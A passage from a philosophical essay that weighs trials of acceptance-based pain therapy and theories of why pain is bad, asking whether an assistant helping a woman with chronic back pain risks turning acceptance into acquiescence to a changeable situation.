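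Programmes that combined acceptance or mindfulness with another treatment, such as exercise, raised acceptance by only 0.11, compared with 0.90 for programmes used on their own. In some trials of the combined programmes, the control group also received the other treatment. Perhaps exercise and relaxation classes also teach people to accept pain, in which case a physiotherapist could be helping patients accept it without mentioning acceptance.

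### Two recent trials

Higher acceptance is only useful to the argument if people also suffer less. Two recent trials gave very different results on this.

In *Effectiveness of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (ACT)*, Castaño-Asins, Sanabria-Mazo and colleagues (2026) report on SPINE-ACT, a trial in Barcelona. Participants were waiting for a first lower-back operation and had at least one psychological risk factor for lasting pain afterwards, such as anxiety or fear of movement. Half were assigned to eight weekly online group sessions of ACT before the operation, plus usual care, and the others had usual care alone.

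The Norwegian trial randomised 122 patients with various kinds of chronic pain to the three-block course or to usual care from their family doctors. The control group took the course three months later, so the two groups can be compared only up to that point.

The table shows average scores before and after therapy, or over the same period for the control group. All the SPINE-ACT scores are from before the operation.

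| Measure | SPINE-ACT: therapy | SPINE-ACT: usual care | Norway: therapy | Norway: usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain intensity (0–10) | 6.0 → 6.3 | 6.6 → 6.9 | 5.2 → 4.9 | 5.3 → 5.0 |
| Interference with daily life (0–10) | 7.7 → 5.8 | 8.3 → 8.4 | no separate measure | no separate measure |
| Anxiety and depression (0–42 in SPINE-ACT, 1–4 in Norway) | 21.5 → 11.7 | 17.7 → 21.0 | 1.9 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 1.9 |
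| Acceptance (0–120) | 32.7 → 61.4 | 35.0 → 32.0 | 56.2 → 61.3 | 54.8 → 56.1 |

The SPINE-ACT results are close to what premise (1) predicts. Patients' pain was as intense as before, but it interfered less with their lives, and their anxiety and depression scores nearly halved.

The results are also suspiciously good, with an effect on acceptance of *d* = 3.04, about four times the average in the review. One psychiatrist gave all the therapy, and the control group had no comparable attention. The main analysis covers only the 54 of the 91 randomised participants who went on to have the operation, although Castaño-Asins and colleagues found a similar pattern when they included everyone. Of those with baseline data, 17 of 43 in the therapy group and 10 of 38 in the control group never had the operation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

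In the Norwegian trial, acceptance rose by a small but statistically significant amount (*d* = 0.32), and both willingness and engagement contributed. No other outcome improved relative to usual care, including pain, catastrophising and quality of life, so people's attitude to pain changed without reducing their distress. Danielsson and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the gain in acceptance may have been too small to affect the other outcomes, and that five-hour days may have been too tiring for people who were already exhausted.

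SPINE-ACT also allows a rough comparison between working on patients' attitude to pain, through therapy, and working on its cause, through surgery. A year after surgery, patients who had received only usual care rated interference at 5.75 on average. The therapy group had reached the same score before surgery, and a year after it they were at 3.3. Intensity did not fall with therapy, but in the usual-care group it fell by about 2.5 points after surgery. Patients were not randomised to have surgery or not, and some would have improved with time, so the match at 5.75 is partly luck. But it gives some support to premise (4), that a system should act where it can do most, as a reason to help with attitudes while a patient waits for surgery, though not as a reason to take her off the waiting list.

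### Whether acceptance does the work

If therapy helps people by increasing acceptance, those whose acceptance rises most should improve most, even among people who had the same treatment. Researchers test this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect works through a change in another factor, such as acceptance. Castaño-Asins and colleagues found no significant effect through acceptance or psychological flexibility on interference or any other outcome, but with 54 people, they could easily have missed one.

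Other researchers have found such effects. Castaño-Asins and colleagues cite *Acceptance as a Mediator for Change in Acceptance and Commitment Therapy* (Cederberg, Cernvall and colleagues, 2016) as evidence that acceptance accounts for some of the improvement in physical functioning. Danielsson and colleagues describe a trial of online ACT in which psychological flexibility and catastrophising both mediated the effects on pain interference and distress. These studies give some clinical support to premise (2), that suffering depends on attitude, but they don't isolate acceptance from the other attitudes that change with it.

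### What happens to the pain itself

Neither recent trial found that therapy made pain less intense than usual care did. Pooled results suggest that it does, slightly. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Acceptance and commitment therapy for patients with chronic pain*, combined 21 trials of ACT against a waiting list or usual care:

| Outcome | Effect after treatment | Effect three months later |
|---|---|---|
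| Pain intensity | −0.37 | −0.57 |
| Interference | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Depression | −0.59 | −0.67 |
| Anxiety | −0.47 | −0.53 |

Right after treatment, the therapy had a smaller effect on pain intensity than on how much pain interfered with daily life. Three months later, the effect on intensity was the larger one, but the margins of error overlap both times. Fewer trials measured the later outcomes, and only three measured interference at that point. These figures therefore don't show that the therapy reduces interference more than intensity.

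Other reviewers are less sure that intensity falls. *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Chronic Pain* (Martinez-Calderon, García-Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed nine earlier reviews and lists benefits for mood, acceptance and functioning, but not intensity. Shahabi's master's thesis, *Effectiveness and acceptability of remotely delivered psychotherapies* (2025), gives the best estimate for remote therapy, combining 66 trials with 8,993 participants. Compared with usual care, remote ACT lowered pain by 0.59 points out of 10, with moderate certainty. That would take the woman's intensity rating from 60 to about 54 on her 100-millimetre line, a change she might not notice. Benefits at later follow-ups were limited, and the dropout rate was about 7 percentage points higher than under usual care.

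Shahabi also found that remote cognitive behavioural therapy reduced depression about as much as ACT did, and anxiety, if anything, slightly more. Traditional forms of that therapy put more weight on changing unhelpful thoughts and less on accepting them. So changing how people think about their pain seems to help, but acceptance may be only one way to do it.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence supports a looser version of premise (1). People who have therapy that includes acceptance training tend to report less distress and less interference with daily life than people who don't, and slightly less pain. It is harder to say whether they find the pain less *unpleasant*, because unpleasantness is not among the eight outcomes that Ye and colleagues pooled. Interference is an imperfect substitute because the usual questionnaire covers walking, work and sleep as well as mood and enjoyment of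 life. A patient's score can improve because she minds the pain less or because she has started walking more.

The comparison with a waiting list also does not control for expectation, which mattered a great deal in the heat experiments. Kästner and Petzke (2026) raise this problem in *Digital Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Chronic Pain*, an editorial on a trial of a seven-module online programme that German doctors can prescribe. Pain interference fell by 0.65 standard deviations relative to a waiting list, but only about half the participants finished all the modules, and about half were also seeing a psychotherapist in person.

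### The action half

Researchers have studied patients' acceptance far more than their committed action. Sanabria-Mazo and colleagues could pool 38 trials that measured acceptance immediately after treatment, but only four, with 409 participants, that measured committed action. The effect on committed action was *g* = 0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.33) immediately after treatment and 0.18 (−0.07 to 0.44) at long-term follow-up. Four small trials also measured whether people lived more by their values. The estimate slightly favoured the control groups (−0.17), but the interval (−0.85 to 0.51) is so wide that the result is almost uninformative.

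None of these effects was statistically significant, but null results from four trials don't show that there is no effect. The long-term interval for committed action includes effects as large as the long-term effect on acceptance. Also, one of the four trials compared ACT plus exercise with physical therapy, which gets people moving too. The results do make it unlikely that committed action rises as much as acceptance does immediately after treatment. This is poor evidence for a therapy in which acceptance is supposed to serve action.

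There is better evidence that patients say they do more. Ye and colleagues found a fairly large reduction in functional impairment (−0.74), and activity engagement rose in Norway. Engagement makes up more than half of the acceptance questionnaire, so some of the evidence about acceptance is evidence about action. But these are all self-reports, and Castaño-Asins and colleagues had no data on who returned to work or physical tests of what patients could do.

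Testing the strong version of the argument, that attitudes come first, requires evidence about attitude training by itself, and most of the ACT results don't provide it. Ye and colleagues excluded any therapy that had only an acceptance component or only a commitment component, so their figures describe patients who learned acceptance and also worked out what they valued and made plans to act on it. An assistant that taught the woman to notice her ache but left out the letter to her employer would be offering a different treatment from the one they studied.

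Mindfulness courses are a closer match for that assistant, since they generally spend little time on planning action. In Sanabria-Mazo and colleagues' review, mindfulness courses raised acceptance about as much as ACT did (0.83 and 0.74). But the same reviewers describe earlier findings on interference as strong for ACT and only moderate for mindfulness, as one would expect if ACT's action half contributes something. Neither their review nor Ye's covers whether patients later sought treatment or changed their working conditions, so we can't tell from the trials whether people who accept their pain do less about its causes.

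## Whether pain is bad because of how it feels or because it is minded

People who learn acceptance tend to report less distress, but this doesn't settle what made their pain bad, and the argument needs an answer. If suffering depends on attitude (premise 2) and is what is bad about pain (premise 3), the woman with back pain could lose everything bad about her ache while it still hurt. But if pain is bad because it hurts, her ache would remain bad for as long as it hurt.

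Everyday pains do little to settle this question, because people usually mind pains more when they hurt more. Philosophers have therefore looked closely at a few neurological patients who seem to feel pain but not mind it at all.

### Patients who smile at pinpricks

In 1928, the clinicians Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with brain damage. When they pricked her right palm, she smiled, winced a little and said, "Oh, pain, that hurts." Then she laughed, held the hand out further and turned it so they could reach every side. Neurologists call her condition pain asymbolia.

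*Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain, 2014) collects later clinical reports. Most of the patients had insula damage after a stroke or tumour. In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues examined six patients, none of whom pulled away from painful stimuli, grimaced, or became angry with the people hurting them. But the patients' heart rate and sweating increased, as other people's do.

The researchers also gave electric shocks of increasing strength to three of the six patients. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) reports that these patients began to call the shocks painful at an average of 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. The gap between the strength they first called painful and the strength they found intolerable was over 600% greater than in the healthy group.

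The patient agrees that the pinprick hurts, and it is hard to believe that she is any worse off for it. This seems to be the evidence premise (3) needs. But an explanation of asymbolia also has to cover the fact that most of these patients were indifferent to dangers that had not yet caused them any pain. They showed no fear when investigators came at them with hammers, knives and needles. One man recognised the horn of a lorry bearing down on him, did nothing, and was lucky to survive. Another patient jammed objects into her own eyelids.

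### What the patients have lost

Nikola Grahek, who made asymbolia well known among philosophers, thought that these patients have the sensation of pain without the unpleasantness that ordinarily comes with it and moves us to act. This explains why they smile at pinpricks, but not why one of them ignored a lorry, since people who can't feel pain at all still try to avoid injury.

Klein (2015), in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that in asymbolia the pain itself is normal, but the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. He compares them to someone who hears a policeman shout "Stop or I'll shoot!" without realising that the policeman is talking to them. He also links asymbolia to depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from their own bodies or experiences.

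If Klein is right, not minding pain can be a deficit. Asymbolics, some of whom put their fingers in flames, would score very low on a scale of how much people mind their pain, so they would count as successes for a system built to lower that score. The woman's therapist hopes only that she will stop fighting the ache while still caring about her back. The scale can't distinguish this from an asymbolic's indifference, so a low score is not enough to show that someone is doing well.

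Bain thinks Grahek and Klein are each half right. In his view, asymbolics have stopped caring about their bodies, and as a result their pain is no longer unpleasant. If it were as unpleasant as anyone else's, he asks, why would they deny this, and why wouldn't they grimace? He argues that an unpleasant pain represents damage to one's body as bad. Damage to a body feels bad only to someone who cares about that body, just as only someone who cares about a vase will be afraid for it when a rock falls toward it.

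This makes asymbolia much less useful to the argument that pain is bad because it is minded. That argument depends on people with asymbolia having an unpleasant experience they don't mind, but if Bain or Grahek is right, they have a sensation that isn't unpleasant. Someone who thinks pain is bad because it feels unpleasant can agree that such a sensation isn't bad.

Patients who had lobotomies for chronic pain may be a better example. They said they still felt the pain but no longer minded it, yet they winced and pulled away from new pains as before. Bain suggests, following Price, that the operation made them less anxious about the chronic pain and its causes without making the pain less unpleasant. If so, a person can stop minding a pain that is still unpleasant. However, these patients had also become relaxed about many other things.

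### Whether asymbolia is pain at all

Griffith and Kind doubt that asymbolics feel pain. The patients' statements are less consistent than the famous quotations suggest. When Schilder and Stengel pricked their 1928 patient's left hand and asked whether it hurt, she said it did, but that she didn't know what it was, and perhaps her heart hurt. Two of the ten patients Schilder and Stengel described in 1931 remembered someone inflicting pain on them but said they had not felt it. In a 1948 report, two patients insisted that a pin did not hurt even when it drew blood.

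Many of these people also had aphasia, a difficulty in understanding or producing language, which makes their answers hard to interpret. Five of the ten patients from 1931 recovered from asymbolia as they recovered from aphasia. Griffith and Kind conclude that asymbolia is probably a symptom of several disorders. They compare it to muteness, which can result from brain damage or loss of the larynx.

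They also raise a logical problem. If pain is essentially a compound of sensation and unpleasantness, then the sensation alone is not pain, so nobody who holds this view can also say that asymbolics feel pain. But this argument works only if pain has strict necessary conditions, and many kinds of thing do not. Human beings typically have kidneys, but a person on dialysis who has none is still human. Unpleasantness could likewise be typical of pain without being necessary for it.

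The doubts about the patients' testimony are more serious, but some can be answered. A stroke can damage several mental functions at once, so it is unsurprising that people with one unusual deficit have others too, and a few patients had asymbolia with little or no aphasia. Patients who never described anything as painful may have been misdiagnosed. There is also evidence from people without asymbolia. Bramble notes in *Passé Pains* that injured people who receive morphine often report that they feel the pain but no longer care about it, though reports from people on that much morphine aren't fully reliable either.

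A theory of what makes pain bad shouldn't rest on so few patients when clinicians can't agree on what those patients feel. Bain himself makes his conclusions conditional on the disorder existing as described. The theories have to be judged mainly on more ordinary pains.

### If the feeling is what is bad

The most natural theory is that pain is bad for us because of how it feels. Its great strength is that it seems to need no further explanation. As Brady observes, if someone didn't understand that pain is bad because it hurts, we would not know what to say to them.

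Suppose the woman still marks 75 for unpleasantness after two months of acceptance exercises, but has stopped minding the ache. On the felt-quality view, the ache is as bad for her as before, whereas a painkiller that halved the rating would have made it less bad. She may still be better off in other ways, for instance because she sleeps better or worries less about her job.

The main objection is that some people seem unharmed by pains that still feel unpleasant. Besides asymbolics, Bramble describes a monk who feels pain but, after years of meditation, doesn't mind it. He also mentions routine discomforts, such as vaccinations and the turbulence he now reads through on flights. People even enjoy some pains, like the burn of very spicy food or the pang from pressing a loose tooth with the tongue. Bramble finds it hard to believe that any of these pains is bad for the person who has it.

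A defender of the felt-quality view can say that a vaccination would be very slightly better without the sting, and that adults ignore the sting because it is so slight. The philosopher Gwen Bradford replies with the example of her own hands, which ache from typing. She agrees that she could type faster without the ache, but she doesn't care whether she has the feeling and can't see that losing it would in itself make her better off. This is fairly persuasive for a mild ache but less so for nine years of back pain, where the argument also needs to hold.

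In *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, Brady raises a different objection, that headaches, nausea, grief and boredom share no single feeling. If unpleasantness were a distinctive feeling, we should be able to find it by looking inward, and many people can't. Some defenders reply that unpleasantness is an aspect of other feelings, not a separate one. The objection is also weaker against a claim about pain alone, since an aching back and a burnt hand feel more like each other than either feels like boredom.

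The cases of indifference also don't rule out the view that pain is bad because of how it feels. Kahane, in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, argues that even if pain is bad only when someone dislikes it, it could still be bad because of how it feels. Dislike might have to be present without being what makes pain bad, much as a fire needs oxygen but oxygen is not the fuel.

### If the minding is what is bad

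Brady defines suffering by minding, but he also thinks unpleasantness itself includes an attitude, the first-order desire not to have the sensation. He therefore may not support premise (3). Nobody notices this desire by introspection. Brady calls such desires "theoretical posits", which philosophers need to explain why unpleasant experiences move us to act.

If training only stopped the woman from minding her pain, that first-order desire would remain. She would no longer suffer in Brady's sense, but the pain would still be unpleasant. Brady thinks pain is bad because it hurts, so on his view her pain would still be bad.

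He also thinks that minding is useful. Without it, pain might not keep a person thinking about an injury or motivate her to overcome lethargy. Jennifer Corns replied that unpleasantness can do both without minding, and that wanting a feeling to stop can lead people to treat the feeling instead of its cause. Each could be right about the woman on different days. Minding her pain might make her finish the letter to her employer, or it might make her take another tablet and go back to lifting boxes.

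On Corns's own theory, people suffer when, and only when, something significantly disrupts their agency. The woman would suffer for as long as her back kept her from working and sleeping, however calmly she took it. A trial's scores for interference with daily life would be a better guide to suffering than ratings of unpleasantness. Brady objects that falling in love is also very disruptive, because people in love can't eat, sleep or think and they neglect their friends, but that they are blissfully happy.

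*Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017) makes a much stronger claim about minding. It argues that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for a person if and only if she has no craving to change it. A craving is a consciously felt need for something in the present experience to be different. On this view, pain without any such craving isn't bad, and intense pleasure is no better than contentment.

Gloor asks us to imagine lying half-asleep in a comfortable bed at three in the morning. You could have the most intense pleasure of your life if you walked through the cold for a minute, but after two hours you would go back to sleep and forget it. He thinks it would be perfectly fine to stay in bed, because nothing about your present experience needs to change. Many people will agree, which is some support for his view of pleasure. His view of pain relies on asymbolia and on Buddhist reports of detachment.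 He says these support it only if they work as described, which is in considerable doubt for asymbolia.

A person with severe depression may have no will to change anything yet plainly be in a bad state, which seems to contradict Gloor's theory that a state is bad only if it contains a craving. Gloor replies that she lacks hope and drive but still urgently wants to feel better, and that if she didn't, we wouldn't call her state bad. The first claim is plausible, but the second comes close to making the theory true by definition, because it rules out in advance any bad experience without a craving. Another difficulty is that dreamless sleep has no cravings either, and Gloor accepts that it is therefore among the best states a person can be in.

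Of all these theories, tranquilism is the closest to premise (3). If the woman didn't crave any change in her ache, it would not be bad as an experience, even at 75. But tranquilism gives her no special reason to practise acceptance, because it doesn't matter how the craving goes away. In one of Gloor's examples, a man at work longs to be at the beach, then enjoys a conversation with a colleague and forgets about it. According to tranquilism, that is as good for him in that moment as going to the beach. By the same reasoning, a film or a strong painkiller would work as well for the woman as an exercise in noticing the ache.

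Gloor also says that tranquilism is not a complete moral theory. It covers only the value of experiences, and people have goals as well. The woman may want lighter work because, on reflection, she thinks she should protect her back. That goal could still matter on an evening when she has no cravings.

### Whether acceptance can cancel the badness

In *The badness of pain*, Bradford (2020) tries to keep what is attractive in both approaches. Conditionalists hold that an unpleasant feeling is bad only if the person has a certain attitude toward it, such as dislike. On her view, which she calls reverse conditionalism, an unpleasant feeling is bad because of how it feels, and no further attitude is necessary. But she thinks certain attitudes, such as welcoming or accepting the feeling, can cancel its badness.

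She compares this to other cases in which one part of a whole changes the value of another part. Sadness is normally bad for us, but a reader who relishes the sadness of a good novel is not worse off for it. The sadness is still unpleasant, and its unpleasantness is part of what the reader enjoys.

Brady's account implies that the woman absorbed in a film isn't suffering, but for Bradford any unpleasantness that remains is still bad, because she has stopped thinking about the ache without accepting it. Acceptance would cancel that badness, and distraction can't. This makes reverse conditionalism the most promising theory for anyone who wants to give acceptance training a special role, although a treatment that took the ache away would remove the badness just as completely.

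Bramble objects that if a pain is bad until someone accepts it, then accepting it looks like the wrong response to something bad, and he doubts that an irrational attitude could make the pain harmless. He thinks adults stop caring about the sting of a vaccination because they realise it doesn't matter, whereas on Bradford's view it doesn't matter because they have stopped caring. He also points out that people can become indifferent to grief or guilt without those feelings ceasing to be bad for them.

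His last objection is that if an attitude can cancel the badness of a pain, it is unclear why the two must occur at the same time. Suppose they need not, and the woman eventually accepts all nine years of her back pain. It would then follow that none of it was ever bad for her, which is absurd.

I think Bradford can answer this last objection. If the cancelling works because the feeling and the attitude are parts of one whole, they have to belong to the same experience, and tonight's acceptance is not part of an ache from six years ago. Accepting pain need not be irrational either. People who practise acceptance in therapy don't have to believe that their pain is harmless. They may accept it because fighting it is too great a burden, which can be a good reason. But this reason shows only that acceptance is useful, and Bramble could fairly ask why a useful attitude should change the value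 of the pain itself.

He agrees that pains are bad because of how they feel, but his own theory is that they stop being bad once they are "just more of the same". He thinks a person is harmed because her life as a whole contains some pain of a certain kind, so another pain of exactly that kind does her no further harm in itself. Sages have been through a great deal, and in being indifferent to their pains they recognise that these have become, as he puts it, objectively boring.

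The woman has had her ache for nine years. If tonight's ache is no different from the earlier ones, then on Bramble's theory it isn't bad for her in itself, and similar aches stopped being bad for her years ago, when she still minded them very much. Acceptance would then correct her mistake without removing anything bad.

That is hard to believe. Bramble thinks this is because, when we imagine years of the same pain, we also tend to imagine despair or the loss of pleasures, which really are bad. He allows that repeated pain can do harm through its effects, and that people can be justified in taking painkillers for it. But suppose a patient needs two identical operations, will remember neither, and has the first without an anaesthetic. The pain of the second would be exactly the same and have no further effects. If Bramble is right, she would be no worse off for going without an anaesthetic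 again, but I doubt that many patients would agree.

Repetition can't explain the effects of acceptance in the laboratory either. Haspert's volunteers found the same heat less unpleasant when they accepted it. Bramble might say their pains were too new for indifference to be fitting, which would make the quick results of acceptance training a kind of error, at least for beginners.

### If suffering is about the situation

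Kauppinen (2019), in *The World According to Suffering*, objects that Brady's account focuses too much on the sufferer's own state of mind. A mother whose child has died in an accident is clearly suffering, but she may have no desire for her grief to stop, because she thinks it is the right response to what has happened. She wants her child back, which is a desire about the world rather than about her own state of mind.

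Kauppinen concedes that Brady's account fits bodily pain better than it fits grief, but he thinks it leaves something out even for bodily pain. On his own theory, to suffer is to see one's whole situation in a negative light. The situation seems to call for change, the person feels an aversion to it, and she believes that she can't change it, at least for now. This outlook must also be pervasive, either because it affects how she sees most things or because her thoughts keep returning to one thing.

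Kauppinen's example is an infected wisdom tooth. At first it was only sore, so he took painkillers and booked a dentist for later in the week. Then the painkillers stopped working. He couldn't sit, stand or lie down, his children's ordinary requests infuriated him, and he could think about nothing else until a dentist agreed to see him within half an hour. He distinguishes the unpleasantness of the pain itself in such cases from the unpleasantness of being displeased at the situation.

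Much of the woman's trouble is displeasure at her situation, including the bad nights and the threat to her job. If her employer wrote back tomorrow to offer lighter duties from next month, her suffering might ease before her duties changed, because her situation would no longer seem beyond her control. Kauppinen's list of ways to relieve suffering begins with changing the person's situation. It also includes changing her beliefs about it, ceasing to care about what she might lose (the Stoic method), and widening her attention to take in what is good.

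So even if suffering were the only bad thing about her pain, it wouldn't follow that the assistant should start with the breathing exercise. The letter to her employer can also change how she sees her situation, and unlike the exercise, it might make the more hopeful view true.

Combining Kauppinen's theory with premise (3) also creates a problem. He says that pain which doesn't transform a person's outlook isn't suffering, however intense it is. On this view, someone who steps on a child's Lego brick is hurt a good deal but isn't suffering. If only suffering were bad, there would be nothing bad about that pain. It seems much more sensible to say that the pain is bad and that suffering is worse.

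### The missing rating

The argument uses the word "suffering" in premises (1), (2) and (3), but no single meaning of the word works in all three.

If suffering means an unpleasant experience that the person minds, premise (2) is true by definition and needs no experimental support. But premise (1) then loses most of its evidence, because nearly all the laboratory studies measured unpleasantness and did not ask whether people minded it. If suffering just means unpleasantness, the experiments are relevant to premise (1), but premise (3) becomes the claim that pain is bad because it is unpleasant. That claim is close to the felt-quality view, and it is a reason to make the woman's pain less unpleasant by whatever means work best.

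Imagine that she rates her ache on three lines instead of two, and marks 60 for intensity, 75 for unpleasantness and 80 for how much she minds it. Here are two ways in which acceptance training might go:

| | Intensity | Unpleasantness | Minding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 75 | 80 |
| Outcome A | 60 | 75 | 30 |
| Outcome B | 60 | 45 | 30 |

In outcome A, the ache feels as bad as ever, but she takes it differently. This is the outcome the theories would disagree about. Gloor would say her experience has improved a great deal, if her minding is a craving in his sense. On the felt-quality view, the pain is no less bad in itself.

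In outcome B, the ache also feels less unpleasant. Almost everyone can agree this is an improvement, and a defender of the felt-quality view can explain it without mentioning minding. The more favourable laboratory results look like B with the last column missing. These results can't show that minding is what matters, because the feeling changed too.

Even if unpleasantness is itself a kind of attitude, an assistant could not change that attitude instead of what she feels, because on both Brady's and Bain's theories the attitude is part of the unpleasant experience. On Brady's theory, a fall from 75 to 45 could mean that she has a weaker desire not to have the sensation. On Bain's, it could mean that the state of her back no longer strikes her as so bad. Either may be correct, and the fall would then be a change of attitude, but it would also be a change in her experience. This attitude is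 also different from the second-order attitude that the argument was about, since it concerns a sensation or a back and not an experience.

Bain says that an unpleasant pain can represent bodily damage accurately or inaccurately. A less unpleasant ache may be a better guide to the condition of the woman's back if it has healed as far as it is going to and ordinary movement can't hurt it, but a worse guide if lifting boxes is still injuring her. She would mark 45 in either case, so an assistant would have to find out about her back in some other way.

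Researchers could reduce some of this uncertainty by taking all three ratings before and after acceptance training and looking for people who resemble outcome A. Finding many of them would be real evidence for premise (2). Premise (3) would still be a philosophical claim, and people who accepted all the ratings could disagree about whether the ache had become any less bad.

The makers of an assistant can't wait for that disagreement to end, but they can check which outcomes depend on it. Outcome B is an improvement on nearly every theory here, except Bramble's when the pain is purely repeated, while Outcome A improves the pain itself on only some of them. Other things being equal, this is a reason to prefer help that makes the ache less unpleasant over help that only stops her minding it. It is not a reason to prefer acceptance training to physiotherapy or lighter work, since either of those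 might also lower the 75, and perhaps the 60 too.

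## When acceptance becomes acquiescence

Suppose the acceptance exercises work. The woman with back pain still packs orders, but the ache bothers her less, she sleeps better, and she hasn't finished her letter asking for lighter duties. She has lost nothing if her employer would have refused, but if her employer would have agreed, feeling calmer has kept her from improving a bad job.

Acquiescence means no longer objecting to or acting against a condition that one could change and has reason to change. Acceptance is supposed to leave people free to act, though the few trials of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) that measured committed action found no clear increase in it. Acceptance and acquiescence are hard to tell apart from outside, because someone who has accepted her pain and someone who has acquiesced in its cause may both have stopped complaining.

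Acquiescence is also easier than protest. Solak (2021) points out that protesting brings social, material and psychological burdens, and that regulating one's own feelings may be less burdensome than pursuing social change. A breathing exercise is likewise easier for the woman than an argument with her manager. Under premise (4), that counted in favour of working on attitudes, but the easier option can leave the cause unchanged.

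### Two questions to ask about distress

Whether acceptance is a good response depends largely on whether anyone can change the condition and whether the distress is what philosophers call fitting, meaning that it responds to something that matters. Fear is fitting when there is danger, and grief when there has been a loss.

| Case | Can anyone change the condition? | Does the distress respond to something that matters? |
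|---|---|---|
| Incurable pain | Not at present | Often not, if the pain no longer warns of damage |
| A treatable illness | Yes | Yes, a threat to health |
| Grief | No | Yes, the loss of someone loved |
| Guilt after wrongdoing | Not the act, but often the harm | Yes, having wronged someone |
| Anger at unjust treatment | Often, though seldom quickly or alone | Yes, the injustice |

The case for acceptance is strongest for incurable pain, since struggling with it achieves nothing and it no longer gives a useful warning. One Zen practitioner, who thinks most people would benefit from accepting more, limits the advice to this case. He calls pain intractable when only a change in how one perceives it would relieve it. Someone whose hand is in a fire should move it. He warns that advising acceptance more broadly would encourage quietism, a general tolerance of suffering, and even contentment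 with death.

He also sees two difficulties with his own limit. People have to practise on pain they could stop, such as the discomfort of sitting still, because that is the pain they can safely produce. They are also often wrong about which pains they could stop, and pain that is intractable now can become treatable, as it would for someone with fibromyalgia if a new drug worked.

After nine years, the woman might easily conclude that nothing will ease her pain, even though she has never asked for lighter work. An assistant that agreed too quickly would be helping her to acquiesce. The opposite mistake is also harmful, since a patient may spend years going from clinic to clinic looking for a cure that doesn't exist. The assistant should check what she has tried, and check again when the available treatments or her job change.

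Patients who are too accepting of a treatable illness may delay treatment. If Kauppinen had been better at accepting the pain of his infected wisdom tooth, he might not have insisted on seeing a dentist within half an hour. But accepting fear can help patients get treated. Someone who can't bear to think about a lump may put off having it examined, but may book the appointment if they can let the fear be there.

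### Grief, guilt and anger

Grief shows why it isn't enough to ask whether anyone can change the condition. Nobody can bring back a dead child, yet few parents would want a treatment that made them stop minding the death. They might want to sleep, or to get through a day at work. Therapeutic acceptance is compatible with these wishes, because it means letting the grief be present rather than becoming indifferent to it.

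Bramble argues that indifference to grief, loneliness or guilt often indicates that these feelings are so bad for a person that she can't cope with them. At the extreme, he thinks, it can be a sign of madness. But he sees indifference to the sting of a vaccination as part of growing up. The same fall in a distress score could therefore reflect maturity or breakdown, and a bereaved man who has gone numb would score like one who is recovering well.

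People can also lose distress without going numb. Halfway through his second ten-day meditation retreat, one meditator reached a state of equanimity that he preferred to bliss. His back still hurt, but the pain was somehow all right. At one point, images of all his friends dying horribly came to mind, and he watched them without finding them bad or painful, feeling that nothing needed to change.

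He sounds like a man who could cope. He was warm, well fed and relaxed, and his friends were presumably fine. Being undisturbed by images is different from being undisturbed by real deaths, and a state that lasts for part of a retreat may do no harm. Feeling the same way at a friend's funeral, or when a friend rang to say she was in danger, would be much more worrying. He reports that afterwards he still wished for others to be free from suffering, although the project felt less pressing than before. He couldn't tell whether going further would bring wisdom or confusion, and he could hardly settle this while in the state, since questions about how to improve the world had stopped making much sense to him.

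With guilt, unlike grief, there is usually something left to do. *A Theory of Guilt Appeals*, a review of research on guilt and behaviour, describes guilt as distress combined with a sense of personal responsibility for harming someone. Guilt can prompt people to confess, apologise and repair the relationship. The review notes that the German word *Schuld* means both guilt and debt. This suggests what is wrong with simply meditating guilt away, since the guilty person feels better but still owes something to the person she wronged.

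Anger at injustice is a harder case, because acting on it often fails and sometimes makes things worse. Amia Srinivasan argues in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when it is counterproductive. Victims may then have to choose between fitting anger and their own interests, and she considers having to choose a further injustice. If she is right, an assistant that advised an underpaid worker to let go of her anger might be giving prudent advice, but it would be wrong to suggest that her anger was a mistake.

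This doesn't mean that people should feel as much fitting distress as possible. A parent can grieve appropriately without grieving every hour, and a guilty person who has apologised and made amends has good reason to let the guilt fade. The Buddhist and Stoic teachers would go further and deny that grief or anger is ever required. But they offer that view as part of a whole way of life, and someone who only wants help sleeping would have to take on a great deal to adopt it.

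### Preferences that shrink to fit

Sometimes a person feels no distress because she has stopped wanting what she can't have. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has shrunk to fit a person's options. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster used the fable against utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. He asked why satisfying those wants should count in an arrangement's favour if the arrangement itself has reduced them.

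The fox changes his mind without noticing. Elster distinguished this from "character planning", in which a person deliberately shapes her desires to suit what is possible, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. He thought sour grapes usually makes people think less of what they can't have, while character planning tends to make them think more of what they can have.

The woman chose her meditation course, so it looks like character planning, but what she comes to believe also matters. If she thinks lighter work would be better for her but is less tormented by not having it, she has accepted her situation for now and would take a lighter job if offered one. If she has decided that lighter work is for people who can't cope, she has probably done what the fox did. In either case, she might give the same rating for how much she minds the ache.

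Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum discussed this problem in their work on poverty. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen described a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Yet widows were among the most deprived people in India, and a government that relied on these answers would have sent its doctors to the widowers instead. Sen's explanation for the widows' answers was that very deprived people learn to take pleasure in small mercies and not to want what seems out of reach.

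Nussbaum's example in *Women and Human Development* (2000) is closer to the warehouse case. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. The women did heavier work than the men for less pay and were never promoted to the skilled jobs. Jayamma didn't protest or even spend much energy being upset, because she thought this was how things were and would remain.

She may have been right that she couldn't change it. A woman who complained alone might have lost her job, but all the women at the kiln might have won better pay by complaining together. This is why the question in the table is whether *anyone* can change the condition. People can easily, and reasonably, each accept something they could have changed as a group, and an assistant that talks to each of them separately sees only the individual's chances.

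### When contentment is not a mistake

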